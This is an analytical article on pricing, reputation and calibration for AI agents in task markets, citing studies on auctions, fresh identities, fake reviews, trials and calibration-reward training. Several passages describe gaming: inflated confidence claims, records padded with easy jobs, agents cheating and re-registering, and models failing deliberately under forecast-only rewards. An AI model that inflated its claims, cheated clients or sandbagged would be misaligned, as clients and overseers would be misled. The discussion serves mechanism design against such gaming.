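Agora takes its costs from price lists. If agents instead set their own prices, a principal can hold a scoring auction, in which the winner offers the best combination of price and quality. Yeon-Koo Che analysed such auctions in 1993, and Fradkin and Krishnan propose them for AI agents. According to *Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (2026), public agencies already weigh price against quality, and some firms choose vendors by cost per unit of performance.

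Suppose a completed task is worth $2 to the principal, who pays only for success. An agent's score could be its probability of success times the difference between $2 and its price.

| | Price | Stated chance | Score from stated chance | Chance from record | Score from record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | $0.33 | 90% | $1.50 | 60% | $1.00 |
| Agent B | $0.625 | 80% | $1.10 | 80% | $1.10 |

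Fradkin and Krishnan ran a live market that used each agent's stated chance of success. They suggest a quality score that combines an agent's calibration record on a benchmark, its reputation on similar tasks and, where possible, the share of its work that an independent checker has accepted.

A principal should use an agent's calibration record to correct the probabilities it states, rather than to give it extra points. An agent that succeeds 40% of the time and always says 40% is perfectly calibrated, but the principal should still prefer one that says 70% and succeeds 80% of the time.

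An agent's owner can also exploit a correction. An owner who knows that the platform treats a stated 90% chance of success as 60% can have the agent state 99%, at least until the agent's track record reflects the change. The owner could also build a good record by having the agent state 90% on many cheap, easy jobs, so that the platform believes the same claim on an expensive, difficult one.

### Protecting a reputation

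*Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) models a labour market in which clients can't see an agent's ability or effort. An agent's reputation is what clients believe about its ability, based on its public history of results, reviews and test scores. Its "self-esteem" is its own belief about its ability, based on that history and private information. The agent can pay to test itself before accepting work, although some abilities only show up on real jobs.

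Zhang and colleagues expect self-esteem to be generally more accurate than reputation because it draws on more information. That is true only if the agent uses the information well, and most of the models in MarketBench did not.

In this model, failure also costs the agent future income by damaging its reputation. On the repair terms, the acceptance threshold is 50%. If a failure also costs $40 in future work, the threshold becomes

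(60 + 40 + 20)/(100 + 60 + 40) = 60%.

An agent that knows its chance of success is 55% will now decline a job that would have been profitable if failure didn't hurt its reputation. If a failure hurts an agent's reputation more than it should, given what it reveals about the agent's ability, agents will turn down useful work. Like a bond, the risk to reputation doesn't deter an agent that wrongly believes its chance is 90%.

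A principal can reduce this problem by comparing each result with other agents' results on similar jobs. An agent that completes 65% of jobs that others complete half the time is doing better than one that completes 95% of jobs that almost every agent completes.

Ranking agents by their Brier scores doesn't solve the problem, because an agent could improve its score by taking only easy jobs, or by taking hopeless ones and correctly forecasting failure. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who knows each job's probability of success, p, averages p(1 − p). That is 0.25 on jobs with a 50% chance of success and about 0.05 on jobs with a 95% chance. To make the scores comparable, all agents should forecast the same jobs.

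*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* simulates a market with public reputations. In its main version, a bid's score is proportional to

reputation^0.6 × (budget/price)^0.4.

An agent with a reputation of 0.8 can charge about 54% more than one with 0.6 and get the same score. The researchers added instructions to think about one's own competitiveness, rivals or long-term plans, in every combination. Agents told to think about their own competitiveness had an average market share of 14.8%, compared with 10.2% for the others.

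This doesn't show that self-assessment improved the work. The market paid a flat fee regardless of quality. In a related comparison, agents with all three instructions won more work but had slightly lower reputations than agents that simply reasoned step by step. When pay depended on quality, the average benefit to clients rose from 0.31 to 0.66 on the simulation's scale.

### Thin and outdated records

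The simulation also has a rule for rating agents with few results:

rating = (S + W × a)/(S + F + W).

S and F are the numbers of the agent's past successes and failures, a is the average for the community, and W is the number of results that average counts for. Suppose the average is 70%. If W is 1, a newcomer's rating rises to 85% after one success or falls to 35% after one failure. If W is 10, it rises only to 73% or falls only to 64%.

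An agent's record can also become outdated when its owner changes the underlying model. The simulation handles changing ability by multiplying all earlier evidence by a factor λ each time a new result arrives. Suppose an update cuts an agent's success rate from 80% to 50%. With λ = 0.85 and W = 1, values the researchers used in some runs, the agent's rating falls to about 58% on average after ten jobs. A simple average over those ten jobs and 100 earlier ones would still be 77%.

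But forgetting old results leaves little evidence behind each rating. With λ = 0.85, an agent's past results never count for more than about 6.7 jobs in total. Even if the agent's ability stayed the same, a rating near 80% would typically be about 10 points above or below its long-run average. If owners had to disclose updates, a platform could keep old results until the model changed, then test the new version.

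### Fresh identities

An owner can also discard an agent's bad record by registering it again. If newcomers start at the community average of 70%, an agent rated 60% raises its rating this way, and its 90% claims are no longer corrected using its old record.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, study what happens when people can easily change their names online. Much cooperation can survive if newcomers accept poor treatment from established participants. New agents, for example, could start with a low rating or take low-paid jobs first. This discourages owners from starting again under a new name, but it also penalises honest newcomers.

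*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can cheat a client, abandon its identity and return under a new one. The model separates how good a reputation is from how much evidence supports it. Cheating is profitable when the immediate gain is larger than the income lost while the agent rebuilds its reputation, plus the cost of returning and any deposit it forfeits.

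Suppose an established agent earns $50 a week and a new one earns $10. If rebuilding a reputation takes ten weeks, cheating costs the established agent $400 in lost earnings, but only $160 if it takes four. A better reputation can also increase the temptation to cheat, because clients entrust the agent with more money. Gatta and colleagues find that larger deposits can deter cheating but may also make honest work more expensive.

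Fake reviews are another way to escape a bad record or fill an empty one. *AgentValve* (2026) examined ratings on three blockchains that use the ERC-8004 registry standard. After it removed feedback from suspicious reviewers, 16%, 78% and 87% of rated agents on the three chains had no feedback left. Xiong and colleagues recommend that every rating refer to a payment or task that others can verify.

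*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) goes further by basing ratings on payments connected to a buyer's trusted network. In simulated attacks, manipulating these ratings cost 20% of the buyers' total spending and was about 23 times as hard as under a standard method. However, a payment doesn't prove that the work was good.

### Paid trial tasks

A platform could instead pay newcomers to do trial tasks. In *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, Pallais (2014) tested a version of this with people. She hired 952 randomly selected workers in an online marketplace and gave them either detailed or coarse public evaluations. Being hired substantially improved workers' later employment, and detailed evaluations improved it further.

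Pallais explains why employers hire too few untested workers. The first employer pays to find out how good a worker is, but other employers also benefit because they can see the worker's public evaluation. Under plausible assumptions, the experiment's benefits to the market exceeded its cost. For the same reason, the platform or the agent's owner should probably pay for an agent's trials, rather than its first client.

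Trials have to be long enough to distinguish good agents from bad ones. Suppose a platform admits agents that complete at least 70% of their trial tasks, and each attempt costs $20 in computing.

| Trial tasks | Cost per agent | Agents with an 80% success rate admitted | Agents with a 60% success rate admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $200 | 88% | 38% |
| 30 | $600 | 94% | 18% |

An owner could keep re-registering a weak agent until it passed, so owners should pay for each new trial. Charging them would also hurt honest newcomers less than permanently low ratings would, since honest newcomers would pay only once.

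Unlike a record of ordinary jobs, a trial lets the platform make agents forecast and attempt every task, including those they would decline, and give rivals the same tasks. An AI agent can also do all 30 trial tasks at once, which a human worker can't. But the results only help if the trial tasks resemble later jobs and the owner doesn't switch to a cheaper model afterwards. Random audits of later work could catch a switch.

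### Training models to know their chances

Records and trials correct a model from outside. Training could improve the forecasts themselves. Developers commonly train models to reason by rewarding right answers and giving nothing for wrong ones, which makes a confident guess as good as knowledge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence q after each answer and used the reward

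correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For an answer with a probability p of being right, the best report is q = p, and the expected reward is then

p − p(1 − p) = p².

The expected reward rises with p, the chance that the answer is right, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true chance. Rewarding only the forecast would encourage the model to fail deliberately, as Brier payments can. Some proper scoring rules still have this problem when combined with a reward for right answers. With the logarithmic score, for example, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence has an expected reward of zero.

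Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and also tested it on six other question sets.

| | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Other tests: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
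| Reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model that was rewarded only for right answers was wrong 37% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same as if it had always reported 100% confidence. The Brier term nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. It also improved discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, which recalibration alone can't do. On unfamiliar questions, discrimination was just as good, but the calibration error was seven times as large as on HotpotQA.

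The reward mattered more than instructions to think about uncertainty. When the researchers gave those instructions to the model rewarded only for right answers, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. But both models stated their confidence after answering, so the experiment resembles reviewing finished work more than deciding whether to accept a job.

### Forecasts before long tasks

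Hathidara comes closer to that decision by training an agent's confidence on whether it completes the whole task. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, Qwen2.5-7B stated its confidence with every action. It attempted each training task six times, and a Brier reward scored each stated confidence against the final result of that attempt.

Before training, the model's confidence at the first action predicted success with an AUROC of 0.56, close to guessing. Four versions of the training raised this to between 0.64 and 0.70 without making the agent worse at the game. The model gave this confidence before seeing the effect of any action, so it was close to a forecast made on accepting a job.

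Expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, but much of this improvement came from the agent learning that it usually fails. Its average confidence across all steps fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. A principal could have made the same correction using the agent's record of successes and failures.

Training also improved the ranking mainly at the start. After a few actions, the untrained agent could already rank tasks fairly well. When Hathidara used confidence from the first three steps to select the more promising half of the tasks, the trained agents succeeded on about 35% of them and the untrained agent on 36%. Training therefore seems to help most when the agent must decide before starting, as in a task market.

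It isn't clear that these gains would carry over to long professional tasks. The agents were small models playing text games, and Hathidara trained and tested them in the same game. Training also helped in a second game, but results in a simulated online shop were inconclusive. To find out, a developer would need to train an agent on one kind of work, such as software repairs, and test its forecasts on another.

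Training on long tasks could also be expensive, because each attempt produces only one final result. The ALFWorld training used 120 rounds of four tasks with six attempts each, or 2,880 games. The same number of repair attempts at $20 each would cost $57,600. But a developer that already trains its model on such repairs has the results, so it could collect a forecast before each attempt and score it at little extra cost.
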